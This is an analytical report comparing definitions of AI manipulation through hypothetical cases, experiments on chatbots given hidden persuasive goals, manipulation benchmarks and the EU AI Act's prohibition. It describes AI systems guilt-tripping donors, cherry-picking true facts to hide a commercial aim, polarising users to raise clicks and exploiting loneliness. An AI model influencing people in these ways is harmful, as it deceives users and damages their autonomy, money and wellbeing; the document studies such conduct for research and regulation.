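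- Benefit: the person's response benefits the system and results from bypassed deliberation, a faulty state of mind or pressure. This is the definition in *Alignment of Language Agents*.
- Hidden: the system intentionally influences the person, who is unaware of it.
- Hidden and harmful: the same, and the person ends up worse off than if the system had not existed.
- Any: the system intentionally influences the person's state, openly or not.
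- Rejected: the person, asked before the influence began, would object to it.

In each of the seven cases, an AI system earns a reward when the person responds as described.

- Smoking warnings: a health agency's system chooses graphic pictures for cigarette packets, and a smoker who sees them buys fewer packets.
- Guilt trip: a charity's chatbot, open about raising money, tells a man who has already declined that children will go hungry because of him. He donates.
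- Selective reports: a rail company's travel assistant shows a traveller true reports of recent plane crashes and nothing else about air safety. She cancels her flight and takes a slower, dearer train, unaware that the assistant exists to sell train tickets. (The case adapts Carroll and colleagues' example of a person who does not want you to fly.)
- Maths tutor: software orders a pupil's exercises so as to change what she believes about mathematics, and her answers improve.
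- Addictive recommender: the film recommender shows addictive films, and viewers get hooked.
- Stand-up prompt: a watch prompts its wearer to stand up, and she does. In one version the purpose is her health. In the other, her insurer secretly pays the watchmaker to meet a target for how often customers stand.
- One-off message: a companion chatbot, trying out replies at random during training, once sends a user a message that covertly plays on her loneliness. She cancels an evening with friends and keeps chatting.

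In the table, "undefined" means the definition gives no verdict until someone supplies the information in brackets. "Varies" means the verdict depends on a fact about the individual.

| Case | Benefit | Hidden | Hidden and harmful | Any | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| smoking warnings | yes | no | no | yes | varies |
| guilt trip | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| selective reports | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
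| maths tutor | no | undefined (what must be hidden) | no | yes | varies |
| addictive recommender | yes | undefined (a variable for habit) | undefined (habit and baseline) | undefined (a variable for habit) | yes |
| stand-up prompt, for health | no | no | no | undefined (what "state" includes) | no |
| stand-up prompt, for the insurer | varies | yes | no | undefined (what "state" includes) | varies |
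| one-off message | yes | no | no | no | yes |

Only the selective reports count as manipulation under all five definitions, although every report is true. The prompt sent for the wearer's health comes closest to being excluded by all five.

Three of the definitions are nested. "Any" requires only that influence be intentional, the second adds that it must be hidden, and the third adds that it must also be harmful. "Any" should therefore cover everything that the other two cover. The benefit and rejected definitions don't require intent, so they fall outside this order. Only they cover the one-off message, which "any" misses even though it covers all intentional influence.

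### Open pressure

The definitions split in almost the same way over the smoking warnings and the guilt trip. Both work openly, so the two definitions that require covertness exclude them, whatever their effects. They could count as covert only if the target misunderstood the aim, or if a technique also counts as covert when the target doesn't understand the psychology behind it, which few smokers could describe.

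The benefit definition includes both cases. *Alignment of Language Agents* lists guilt trips among seven examples of what people might consider manipulative, along with charm, peer pressure, threats to withdraw and playing on fears.

The verdict on smoking is less secure because it rests on the claim that the pictures bypass deliberation. *Alignment of Language Agents* attributes that claim to Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby. But her paper *Between Reason and Coercion* (2012) treats the pictures as an obvious use of fear and contrasts them with a surgeon's choice of words, which works outside the patient's awareness. That puts the pictures closer to what she calls reason-countering influence than to reason-bypassing influence. Public Citizen's *Visual Gut Punch* describes a legal article that goes further, arguing that an appeal to emotion does not by itself make a warning bypass reason. To settle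 the question, one would need to know whether smokers who see the pictures weigh the risks or just recoil from the packet.

The rejected definition has to be applied to each smoker separately. Blumenthal-Barby guesses that most people would endorse the pictures, or at least not repudiate them, but that several would object strongly to any government involvement in what they want. She thinks it makes little sense to talk about the autonomy of "the public", since only individuals have autonomy, and suggests that a policy should aim to respect the autonomy of the majority. That seems a reasonable rule for a packet that everyone sees, but it isn't part of the definition, and it allows an influence that counts as manipulation for a minority of smokers.

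The donor in the guilt trip had already said no, so his initial self presumably objects. If he had asked for the pressure, the verdict would change. Klenk notes that some people may willingly adopt a health assistant that uses effective but manipulative tactics, and leaves open whether their consent makes the tactics legitimate. Under the rejected definition, such an assistant isn't manipulating its user.

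### When all intentional influence counts

The maths tutor case is the main objection to the "any" definition. In their 2023 survey, Carroll and colleagues describe a "more conservative approach" that classifies all intentional influence as manipulative regardless of harm. They attribute it to Kasirzadeh and Evans and to Krueger and colleagues, though neither group quite holds that view in its paper.

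Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, study algorithms that change the data they will later receive. A system that predicts clicks can improve its accuracy by getting better at prediction or by making its users more predictable. For news, they call the second method a form of cheating. But they say that such shifts are not inherently bad. A good collision alarm makes drivers brake, so its predictions of crashes turn out false, which is not a problem. They also don't want to stop good arguments or evidence from changing people's preferences.

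Kasirzadeh and Evans approve of a recommender's incentive to have its recommendations well received, but object to an incentive to achieve this by changing the user's interests and opinions. They call such influence "user tampering". Tampering is "learnable" if the system could gain by changing the user's interests. A system "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations could not affect users' later preferences.

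In their simulation, a recommender made 30 recommendations in a row to a simulated user, choosing each time among a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. Articles from the opposing side polarised users, making them more likely to click on their own side's. A strongly left-wing user started out clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. The recommender learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session testing this user with left-wing and centrist articles. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, followed by left-wing ones, which the user had become more likely to click on.

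The recommender lost about 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 clicks on each right-wing article. But the simulation allowed the chance of a click to rise as high as 0.75, a gain of up to 0.35 on every later left-wing article. If seven right-wing articles pushed the user to that ceiling, the recommender would recover the 2.1 lost clicks after six left-wing ones. If recommendations had no effect on interests, it would never recover the lost clicks, so it would have learned a different policy. Kasirzadeh and Evans found tampering with all of their five simulated users except the centrist.

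The definition was written for media recommenders, but the same comparison can be made for a tutor rewarded for correct answers. If exercises could not change what a pupil knows, the tutor would set only the easiest. The real tutor sets harder exercises early, accepting some wrong answers so that the pupil will get more right later. Like the polarising recommender, it acts differently because changing the person raises its later reward, so the comparison classes both as tampering. The two differ in whether the change is good for the person, or in whether it came about through understanding, but the comparison measures neither.

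Other definitions handle the tutor better but leave some questions open. The pupil knows that the software is trying to teach her mathematics but not why it chose a particular exercise next, so under the hidden definition the verdict depends on whether the aim or the technique must be hidden. Under the rejected definition, the tutor is not manipulative if the pupil wants to learn. If she hates mathematics and would rather be left alone, it is manipulative, and someone would then have to decide whether her parents may consent for her.

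The benefit definition excludes the tutor as long as the pupil improves by understanding. But if the tutor sets a trick question, the pupil confidently gets it wrong, and the surprise helps her learn, then she has briefly adopted a faulty belief and the tutor's reward has gone up. The definition therefore probably covers the trick question, as it covers a joke that plants a false belief.

The "any" definition can be applied to the addictive recommender only if the model includes a variable for the viewer's habit. The two-evening model has one, and in it the algorithm intends to hook some viewers, so the recommender counts as manipulative. Applying the hidden definition also requires knowing whether viewers realise this. The hidden and harmful definition further requires choosing what viewers would do without the system, since an evening with a competitor's app may be no better for them.

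### One prompt, two purposes

The two versions of the stand-up prompt differ only in a fact that the wearer cannot see. *Push or Light* (2025) cites a field study in which 74% of users stood up in response to a smartwatch's stand notification. The paper itself investigates a less noticeable prompt, in which an office dims the lights to get people out of their chairs. If the workers don't know why the lights are dimming, even the version meant for their health would count as manipulation under the hidden definition. If someone explained the system to them on their first day, it probably would not.

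Wording is a poor guide to whether a message is manipulative. *Reaching the last mile?* (2026), on chatbots that support patients, uses six principles to sort example prompts into nudges and manipulation. A prompt that refers to the patient's own goal of walking daily is a nudge. Telling a patient that skipping exercises means failing their family is manipulation, and so is an instruction to exercise with no explanation. These judgements are sensible, but an insurer with a different purpose could copy the approved wording exactly. The principles require a prompt to make its purpose clear, and a reader who doesn't know the real purpose can't tell whether it has. Klenk makes the same point about software that classifies text, since "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or of a harmless conversation.

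The answer therefore depends on why the watch sends the prompt, and one can look for evidence in cases where the two purposes would lead to different behavior. Suppose the wearer sprains her ankle and tells the watch. A system optimized only for her health would stop prompting her, while one tuned to the insurer's target would continue. Klenk suggests a general version of this test, which compares what a system does with what it would have done if its aim had been to reveal reasons to the person.

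Under the benefit definition, the verdict on the insurer's version depends instead on whether the wearer stood because she wrongly thought the prompt was for her health. If she did, she acted on a faulty belief, and the prompt counts as manipulation. If she would have stood for any reminder, the belief made no difference. The definition also covers pressure, so the prompt would count as manipulation if the insurer made the watch threaten a higher premium, even though it would no longer be hidden.

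Under the rejected definition, the answer depends on how someone describes the influence to the person. Blumenthal-Barby shows this with a surgeon who quotes survival rates instead of mortality rates to win a patient's consent. The patient may object if told that the surgeon chose the figures to make consent more likely, but approve if told that the surgeon didn't want to frighten her and thought the operation suited her values. Both descriptions can be true. Similarly, a wearer will probably say no if asked whether she minds a reminder to stand, but may say yes if asked whether she minds her insurer paying for it. Any survey of initial preferences therefore needs a rule about how much to disclose. The fuller description seems the right one, since she would be objecting to the part that the shorter one omits.

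Blumenthal-Barby adds that expectations matter. She thinks most people would accept a shop display that draws attention to expensive items but not a doctor who frames risks to steer a decision. By that reasoning, the insurer's payment is worse if the customer bought the watch as a health device than if the insurer gave it to her.

The "any" definition is undefined for both versions because a reminder may not change anything the modeller has included in the person's state. If her state means her interests and opinions, as it does for Kasirzadeh and Evans, a prompt that gets her out of a chair doesn't change it. The insurer's prompt is then a hidden influence that the supposedly wider definition misses. If her state includes her attention, both versions meet the definition.

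### An accident that does harm

The one-off message is hidden and harmful, but the chatbot picked it at random, so three of the five verdicts depend on intent. Carroll and colleagues use a case like this to argue that a definition without intent is too lax, because it would count something the system does "accidentally" and not consistently. Judging intent here requires knowing whether the chatbot, put back in the same situation many times, would send the message more often than chance.

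The benefit definition includes the message because the user kept chatting and the reward rose, even though the benefit condition is meant to exclude errors. The rejected definition also includes it, because the user would have objected beforehand and the definition applies regardless of how the message came about.

Excluding accidents is reasonable when judging the system but riskier when monitoring its training, because such a system learns what works through random trials. The message earned a high reward, so training will probably make it more frequent and turn the accident into a policy. A monitor that ignored the first message would miss the easiest opportunity to intervene.

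### Changing one choice at a time

The table holds each definition fixed, but the baseline, the person's endorsement and the exemption for reasoning are separate choices, and changing just one of them can reverse a verdict. The clearest examples are the smoking warnings and the selective reports, starting from the "any" definition, under which both count as manipulation.

Suppose that the smoker wants to give up, switches to vaping after seeing the pictures, and is glad of it. *Unintended consequences*, from Washington State University, suggests that this is realistic. It reports that graphic advertisements can make smokers reconsider their habit but, without similar warnings for e-cigarettes, leave some more inclined to vape than to quit. Suppose also that vaping harms him less than smoking, and that he would have quit if both products had carried warnings. The traveller would have flown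 if the assistant had not existed or had given her the full safety statistics. She took the train out of fear, and afterwards she is still frightened and glad that she took it.

| The one change to the definition | Smoking warnings | Selective reports |
|---|---|---|
| no change | yes | yes |
| the person must be worse off than without the system | no | yes |
| the person must be worse off than at the start | no | no |
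| the person must be worse off than with full information | yes | yes |
| the person must object beforehand | no | yes |
| the person must object afterwards | no | no |
| influence through reasoning is exempt, and fear counts as reasoning | no | no |
| influence through reasoning is exempt, and fear does not count | yes | yes |

The traveller is no worse off than at the start because she was at home then and has now reached her destination.

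The verdict on the warnings changes in five of the seven rows, and several of those changes are reasonable. Someone who compares the smoker with a world without warnings, or asks what he wanted beforehand, has good grounds for saying nobody manipulated him. A campaigner who wants warnings on e-cigarettes too can choose the full-information baseline and reach the opposite verdict from the same facts.

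The verdict on the selective reports changes in only three rows, and two of those rows use standards with known defects. The initial state is a poor baseline for anyone who was about to do something, and the traveller's later approval comes from the fear that the assistant caused. The third change, which comes from counting fear as reasoning, is the serious one. A defender of the assistant could call fear a fitting response to a plane crash, but could less easily call it proportionate to the risk when the assistant left out every flight that landed safely. The verdict is therefore fairly stable, but it depends on the omission. If the airline really did have a terrible record and the reports gave a fair picture of it, the fear would be fitting and the traveller would no longer have the faulty state of mind that the benefit definition requires, though the assistant's aim would still be hidden.

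### Broad and narrow definitions

*Alignment of Language Agents* defines manipulation broadly out of a "safety/security mindset", because missing manipulation can be worse than flagging something harmless. The paper takes no position on whether manipulation is always wrong, so a flag is a reason to examine the case and carries no penalty.

The argument can be made exact. Let *M* be the cost of missing a manipulative influence, *F* the cost of flagging a harmless one, and *p* the probability that a given influence is manipulative. Flagging is worthwhile if

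*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If missing a case of manipulation is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, anything with more than a 1/21 (about 5%) probability of being manipulation is worth flagging. With that weighting, a definition that includes smoking warnings and plot twists is tolerable.

Broad definitions are also harder to evade, because each extra condition gives a company another way to fall outside the definition. The insurer could disclose its payment deep in the terms and conditions and deny that it hid anything. Extra conditions also make manipulation harder to prove. If investigators could prove intent, covertness and harm each in 70% of genuine cases, and their successes were independent, they would prove all three in only 34% (0.7³).

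The case for a narrow definition is that useful systems influence people by design. Carroll and colleagues note that almost any AI system in contact with people will influence them, and the maths tutor is useless unless it does. Their later work on changing reward functions extends this to therapy chatbots, whose main purpose may be beneficial influence. *F*, the harm done by a wrong flag, is small when a flag means that a reviewer spends ten minutes on a transcript. It is large when a flag means a ban, or a training penalty that discourages the tutor from teaching. If a wrong flag and a missed case do equal harm, flagging is worthwhile only when manipulation is more likely than not.

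A broad label may also stop being informative. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts any significant shift of opinion as successful persuasion and manipulation, and reports success rates of 82.6% for GPT-5.2 and 98.8% for Gemini-3-Pro in a test of reversing attitudes. These rates show that the models are persuasive, but a model that won people over with excellent arguments would score just as high as one that frightened them. Klenk similarly objects that the benefit definition covers so much that it obscures what manipulation is, and that it may overburden designers with requirements. The definition also groups together problems that need different remedies, since a disclaimer can help against hidden influence but do nothing about guilt.

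Some narrow definitions include harm. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, use "manipulation" and "harmful manipulation" interchangeably. There is also a legal reason to require harm. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) observes that much manipulation is legal, such as promising children rewards for eating vegetables, and that it becomes a legal wrong only on proof of harm beyond social harm. The table shows a drawback of narrow definitions, since the hidden and harmful definition does not count the charity's chatbot as manipulative, however cruel its guilt trip.

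These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they assume different uses for the label. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) separates these uses in its taxonomy of emotional manipulation. The first step is to decide whether something is manipulation, based on signs such as hidden intent or the exploitation of a weakness, not all of which are required. The second is to decide whether the manipulation is wrong. A broad definition is safe in the first step if nothing bad happens to a system that gets flagged. That is realistic when a team reviews transcripts, but not when an automated training penalty acts directly on the flag, so training with such a penalty requires the narrower definition from the start.

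Blumenthal-Barby would replace the word "manipulation" with the neutral term "nonargumentative influence" and a set of questions about awareness, the person's attitude, and the relationship between the two parties. She objects that under the usual classification in bioethics, it counts as manipulation when a professor offers extra credit for attending a lecture, or when someone flatters a spouse to cheer them up after a bad day. In one of her examples, two doctors show patients the same vivid video of what could happen without surgery. One thinks it is the best way to help the patient appreciate the consequences, and the other thinks the patient is an idiot. She finds only the second case objectionable, because the patient senses the contempt and it damages the relationship. Her questions fit a doctor's judgement well, but a developer training a model still has to turn the answers into a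 score.

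## Which definitions experiments and the EU AI Act use

Researchers who measure manipulation and officials who enforce a law against it have to choose a definition, even if they never discuss the choice. For example, an experimenter who compares a chatbot with a leaflet is using the leaflet as a baseline, and regulators make harm a condition if they act only when it is likely.

### A definition based on process

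Google DeepMind's experiments take their definition from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, by Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues. An output of a generative model is manipulative if:

1. the model communicates it to users in a way that is likely to shape, reinforce or change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences;
2. it works by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information;
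3. it is likely to subvert or degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of their decision-making.

Rational persuasion meets the first part but not the other two, so the definition excludes influence that works through reasoning. It also doesn't require incentive, intent or covertness, although the same paper quotes Susser and colleagues' definition, which requires both intent and covertness. The word "likely" means a failed attempt still counts.

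El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish "process harm", which is damage to a person's autonomy or cognitive integrity, from "outcome harm", which depends on what happens next. Manipulation always causes process harm. Both manipulation and honest persuasion can cause outcome harm. For example, good reasons might persuade someone to cook a nutritious meal for a child who turns out to be allergic to an ingredient.

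They focus on process partly because outcomes vary so much from person to person. For example, persuading people to count calories helps some but endangers those who are already underweight. They also think there is wide agreement that the process of manipulation is harmful. People probably do agree on that general claim, but they can still disagree about whether a graphic smoking warning or a guilt trip damages anyone's autonomy.

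### Counting attempts and counting successes

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine studies on three topics in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic and gave their opinion again. They then decided whether to act on that opinion, in one case by giving up or risking part of a bonus payment.

| Subject | The opinion | The choice involving money |
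|---|---|---|
| public policy | whether to support a national policy | donate to a non-profit that shares the participant's final view |
| finance | how to split an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one | stake a bonus on the chosen split |
| health | which of two food supplements is better | give up a bonus for a trial supply |

The non-profits, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers explained this afterwards.

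The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group talked to a model that had a hidden goal and was told to pursue it using particular manipulative tactics. Another talked to a model that had the same hidden goal but was not told to use those tactics, and was told not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The control group read flip cards instead of talking to a model.

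To count attempts, the researchers had a language model label every reply in the policy conversations for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. To measure success, they counted how many people strengthened their opinion, switched sides or agreed to act, compared with the control group. They call this measure "persuasive efficacy" because good arguments may have produced some of the changes.

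The model used at least one of the tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to use them and in 8.8% otherwise. Using them more often did little to increase its success.

| Subject | The two chatbot groups compared with the cards | The two chatbot groups compared with each other |
|---|---|---|
| public policy | both changed opinions more and won more petition signatures | no significant difference |
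| finance | both changed opinions more and got more people to stake money | the manipulative instructions strengthened more opinions, with no difference in switching sides or staking money |
| health | the manipulative instructions made more people switch sides, while the other chatbot strengthened fewer opinions than the cards did | the manipulative instructions made more people switch sides |

Individual tactics did not predict success in a consistent direction either. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to change people less, while those with attacks on other groups or attempts to make people doubt their surroundings tended to change them more. The researchers did not correct these correlations for multiple comparisons. Stubborn participants might also have provoked more appeals to fear, which would make the appeals look ineffective.

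Attempts at manipulation did not predict whether it succeeded, so developers cannot judge a model before release from its replies alone. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that developers need to measure both attempts and success.

The count of attempts also depends on which tactics are listed. The eight tactics leave out cherry-picking and framing choices as gains or losses, which are both in the 2024 paper's longer catalogue. A sales chatbot that chooses which true facts to mention by how well they sell the product could therefore score zero. So could the energy company's chatbot that talks about losing £200 instead of saving it.

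### What a control group can and cannot show

Because the researchers assigned people at random, the differences between the groups come from what each group saw. The control group saw sets of cards that each favoured one option, just as the chatbot did, so the differences measure the chatbot's effect against a baseline that was also an attempt at influence.

The results are odds ratios. If 40% of people who talk to a chatbot switch sides, their odds of switching are 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. The odds ratio is these odds divided by the odds in the control group.

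| Control group | Share who switch sides | Odds ratio for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| reads nothing | 10% | 6 |
| reads weak one-sided cards | 25% | 2 |
| reads strong one-sided cards | 40% | 1 |

The chatbot has the same effect on its own users in every row, but in the last row it looks harmless. Something like this may have happened in the health studies, where the cards were unusually persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted the cards more because they appeared as reviews from focus groups.

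The comparison with cards also does not isolate manipulation, because a conversation differs from a card in other ways, such as letting people ask questions. The researchers suggest that this helped people with the technical details of the finance task. To measure what manipulation adds, the study would need a group talking to an equally capable chatbot that stated its goal and argued honestly. The group without manipulative instructions comes closest, but its chatbot still had a hidden goal and used the tactics in about one reply in eleven.

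The control group is even less informative about harm. In the finance studies, a chatbot promoted the risky fund to some participants and the safe fund to others. The funds were fictional, so nobody could say which participants ended up worse off, and the scoring treats a move in either direction as a success for the chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues use changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for harmful outcomes because causing real harm in an experiment would be unethical. This is a good reason to use a proxy, but this one measures influence rather than harm. Even with a real measure of welfare, comparing group averages could hide individual losses, as the work on counterfactual harm shows.

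The experiment did not measure endorsement. Nobody asked participants beforehand whether they would accept being steered, and they completed the final survey before the debriefing, without knowing about the hidden goal. It would be easy to ask them after the debriefing whether they stood by their new opinions. Their answers would not show what they would have said at the start, but participants would be answering with knowledge of what had happened.

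In the health and policy studies, Indian participants strengthened their opinions less than other participants but were more likely to commit to an action. A definition based on changed beliefs could therefore rank the three countries differently from one based on changed behaviour.

### Hidden motives, good and bad

*The Hidden Puppet Master* treats harm differently, with a taxonomy for first identifying manipulation and then judging whether it is wrong. The signs of manipulation include hidden intent, exploiting a weakness and tailoring the influence to the person. Whether the manipulation is wrong depends on whose interests it serves, how vulnerable the person is, how much power the influencer has and whether the person can undo the result.

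The accompanying experiment applies this separation. Its 1,035 participants in the US and UK each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. Some chatbots had no hidden motive, while others had either a harmful or a beneficial one. Some chatbots also received a profile of the participant. A harmful motive might be to make a lonely person dependent on the chatbot, and a beneficial one to support them without making them dependent. Acting on either motive counts as manipulation if the chatbot hides the motive and exploits a weakness, but only acting on the harmful one is likely to count as wrong.

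Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money, even in high-risk investments, is generally beneficial. Ratings moved by about 16 points on average, counting moves in either direction.

The main analysis measures the size of the change but not its direction, so someone who recognises the chatbot's manipulation and moves 20 points away from its goal counts the same as someone who moves 20 points towards it. This is a reasonable measure of whether a conversation affected people, but a poor one of whether the manipulation worked.

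The researchers also assigned the harm label by deciding in advance which motives were harmful. This is clearer than inferring harm from belief change, but the label describes the chatbot's goal, not what happened to the participant. A person who started investing because of a chatbot with a commercial motive might benefit.

### Labelling text without people

Many benchmarks use no participants and instead have a language model or a human annotator label the text. For example, in *PersuSafety* (2025), by Minqian Liu and colleagues, language models write the persuasion tasks and play both sides of the conversation. The benchmark records whether the persuading model refuses an unethical task and, if it doesn't, which unethical strategies it uses.

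*The Hidden Puppet Master* tests how well such labels track real changes in belief. It uses GPT-4o to label its 1,035 conversations according to the instructions from several earlier benchmarks, then compares the labels with how much each participant's belief changed.

| What GPT-4o judged from the transcript | Correlation with the size of the belief change |
|---|---|
| whether any unethical strategy appears (*PersuSafety*) | −0.02 |
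| whether mental manipulation appears (*MentalManip*) | −0.02 |
| whether manipulation appears, by a test built for courtrooms (*CLAIM*) | 0.04 |
| how persuasive the conversation is, from 1 to 5 (*PersuSafety*) | 0.14 |

Only the last correlation was statistically significant, and it is weak. Asking models to predict the change directly worked better. Four models from 2024 and 2025 read the transcript and the participant's first rating, and their predictions correlated with the real changes at 0.38 to 0.46. The best of them still had a typical error of 20 points, compared with about 22 for guessing the average change for everybody, so reading the conversation helped only a little. Newer models may do better.

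The researchers stress that the labels may still identify tactics, as their makers intended. Labels may also help the people those tactics target. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) found in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* that people's beliefs shifted 78% less towards a chatbot's hidden goal when the interface pointed out the chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation.

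Better labelling could improve these correlations, but transcripts would still lack three things, including the chatbot's incentive. For example, "You lose £200 a year by staying on your current tariff" could come from a chatbot trained to maximise sales or from one trained to maximise customers' savings.

A transcript also has no baseline, since it records only what happened. If the customer signs up, the transcript cannot show whether she would have signed up after reading the company's website instead, or whether a rival's deal would have been better for her.

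A transcript rarely records endorsement either. The customer might have asked for a hard sell, or have told her family never to let her buy anything from a chatbot. The problem is worse in a benchmark with simulated users, because there is no real person whose objection could count. Text labels suit definitions that depend only on the message, such as a ban on false statements or threats. For the other definitions, they can at best help choose which conversations to investigate.

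### Article 5, clause by clause

The EU AI Act's prohibition on manipulation has more conditions than the definition used in any of the experiments. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it if all the conditions below are met.

| Clause | Condition or choice | How the Commission reads it |
|---|---|---|
| the system uses subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness" | covertness | the person is unaware of the influence, of how it works or of its effects |
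| or it uses "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" | intent, apparently | no human has to intend the manipulation |
| "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people | intent or effect | either is enough |
| "by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision" | exemption for reasoning | the influence goes beyond lawful persuasion |
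| causing a decision "they would not have otherwise taken" | baseline | a likely effect on an average person is usually enough |
| in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm" | harm | serious effects on health, finances or property |

The clauses include no test for incentive (whether influencing people raised the system's reward) or endorsement (whether the person is glad of the result).

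The right-hand column comes from *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. According to *Prohibited AI practices* (Radel-Cormann, 2025), the prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, and the Commission adopted the guidelines two days later. The guidelines are not binding, and in January 2026 Simont Braun's *Boundaries Of AI* reported that they still needed formal approval.

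The European Commission reads the word "purposefully" as a description of the technique, not a requirement of intent. A technique qualifies if it is designed to, or objectively aims to, influence people in a way that undermines their free choice. The Commission calls a provider's intent to distort behaviour "a sufficient, but not a necessary, condition". The prohibition can therefore cover manipulative techniques that a model learns from its training data, or learns because the people who rate its answers approve of them. The Commission's guidelines cite the 2023 survey by Carroll and colleagues for the first case.

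The guidelines make an exception for manipulation that is "merely incidental", provided that the company took suitable precautions against any significant harm that was reasonably likely. The formal definitions similarly exclude accidents, but under Ward and colleagues' definition, whether an outcome was an accident depends on the system's reasons, while under the guidelines it also depends on what the company did to prevent it. Two identical chatbots could therefore get different verdicts if only one of the companies had tested its product.

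The Act does not require covertness either. Its preamble extends the prohibition to people who know about an attempt to influence them but cannot control or resist it. That includes the viewer who understands the addictive film and watches anyway, whom the disclosure test did not cover.

### The law's baseline and its threshold for harm

The phrase "would not have otherwise taken" is a counterfactual, and the guidelines apply a test from consumer law to it. Authorities ask whether the technique is likely to affect an average member of the group it targets, so they need not prove that a particular person would have decided differently. They may look at particular individuals if the manipulation is highly personalised. Consumer law assumes that the average person is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. A trick that works only on unusually trusting people could therefore be allowed,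 unless the authority looks at those people separately.

Under the Commission's guidelines, an informed decision requires knowledge of the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's behaviour. This is close to the full-information baseline. The Commission also draws on case law to say that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision. The rail company's true but selective crash reports would probably count as misleading in this sense.

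They would probably fail on harm, though. Recital 29, in the Act's preamble, describes the relevant harms as sufficiently important effects on physical health, psychological health or financial interests. Under the guidelines, authorities should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort do not normally qualify. A slow and expensive train journey presumably would not either. Harm to other people does count, which settles a question the organ donor case left open.

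Lost autonomy isn't on the list of main harms, even though protecting autonomy is a stated purpose of the prohibition. This is the largest difference from the DeepMind definition, which counts damage to autonomy as harm in itself. Akbulut and colleagues deliberately set their threshold lower than the Act's, partly because small harms to individuals could add up to a large harm to society. The European Commission treats scale as relevant but also says the effect on each individual should be material and significant, so many small harms would not seem to be enough.

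In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook accepts that the Act covers harms that accumulate, but doubts that it will prevent a chatbot from worsening someone's mental state over months of conversations that each seem insignificant. Under the guidelines, cumulative effects count and harm from addiction-like behaviour need not appear at once, which partly addresses this concern. Proving that the conversations caused the decline would still be difficult, particularly if the person was already unwell.

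### Criticism from before the final text

Franklin and colleagues criticised the version of the Act that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, mainly for not defining its key terms. The final Act still does not define subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The guidelines partly fill this gap, and their interpretation of "subliminal" is almost the same as the broad definition that Franklin and colleagues had recommended.

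One proposed test for "purposefully manipulative" combines incentive, intent and covertness, and comes from the 2023 preprint by Carroll and colleagues. Regulators could apply part of it before anyone was hurt, by inspecting a system's training. But the test would miss pressure applied openly, and it requires proof of an aim, which the Commission's reading does not. The Commission's version seems better suited to enforcement, because a company can't escape it by showing that nobody wanted the result.

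Franklin and colleagues also objected that the draft protected people's behaviour but not their preferences. A system could change what someone wants today, and the harmful behaviour might follow only years later. The final text still refers to behaviour. The guidelines mention the formation of opinions and beliefs, but the person must still be likely to make a different decision and cause or suffer significant harm as a result. Of the two Bobs, the Act would therefore protect only the one who acts on his conspiracy theories.

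Their definition of an informed decision is less successful. It requires full comprehension, accurate information, an understanding of the AI's influence, and the absence of subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The last requirement makes the law circular, because the law would then define manipulation as what impairs an informed decision, and an informed decision as one made without manipulation. The Commission's definition avoids this by mentioning only what the person needs to know.

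They wanted to widen the 2023 draft's prohibition on exploiting people's personality traits to all psychological traits, but the law became narrower instead. Article 5(1)(b), which prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities, now covers only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Loneliness does not qualify, although according to the guidelines Article 5(1)(a) may cover its exploitation.

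### Enforcement up to December 2026

A company that breaks either prohibition can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities enforce the rules for most AI systems. The Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models and AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

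The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and it first used them on 29 August to request information about the security and monitoring of models, and about copyright and training data. The requests did not concern manipulation under Article 5. But Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the large-scale risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. Experiments like DeepMind's are relevant to that duty because they can warn of a risk before anyone has suffered significant harm.

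Regulators have also pursued chatbots under older laws. The Italian data protection authority's July 2026 decision against the companion service Character.AI, described in Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children*, rests on data protection law. The case concerned privacy notices and age checks, so the authority didn't need to define manipulation.

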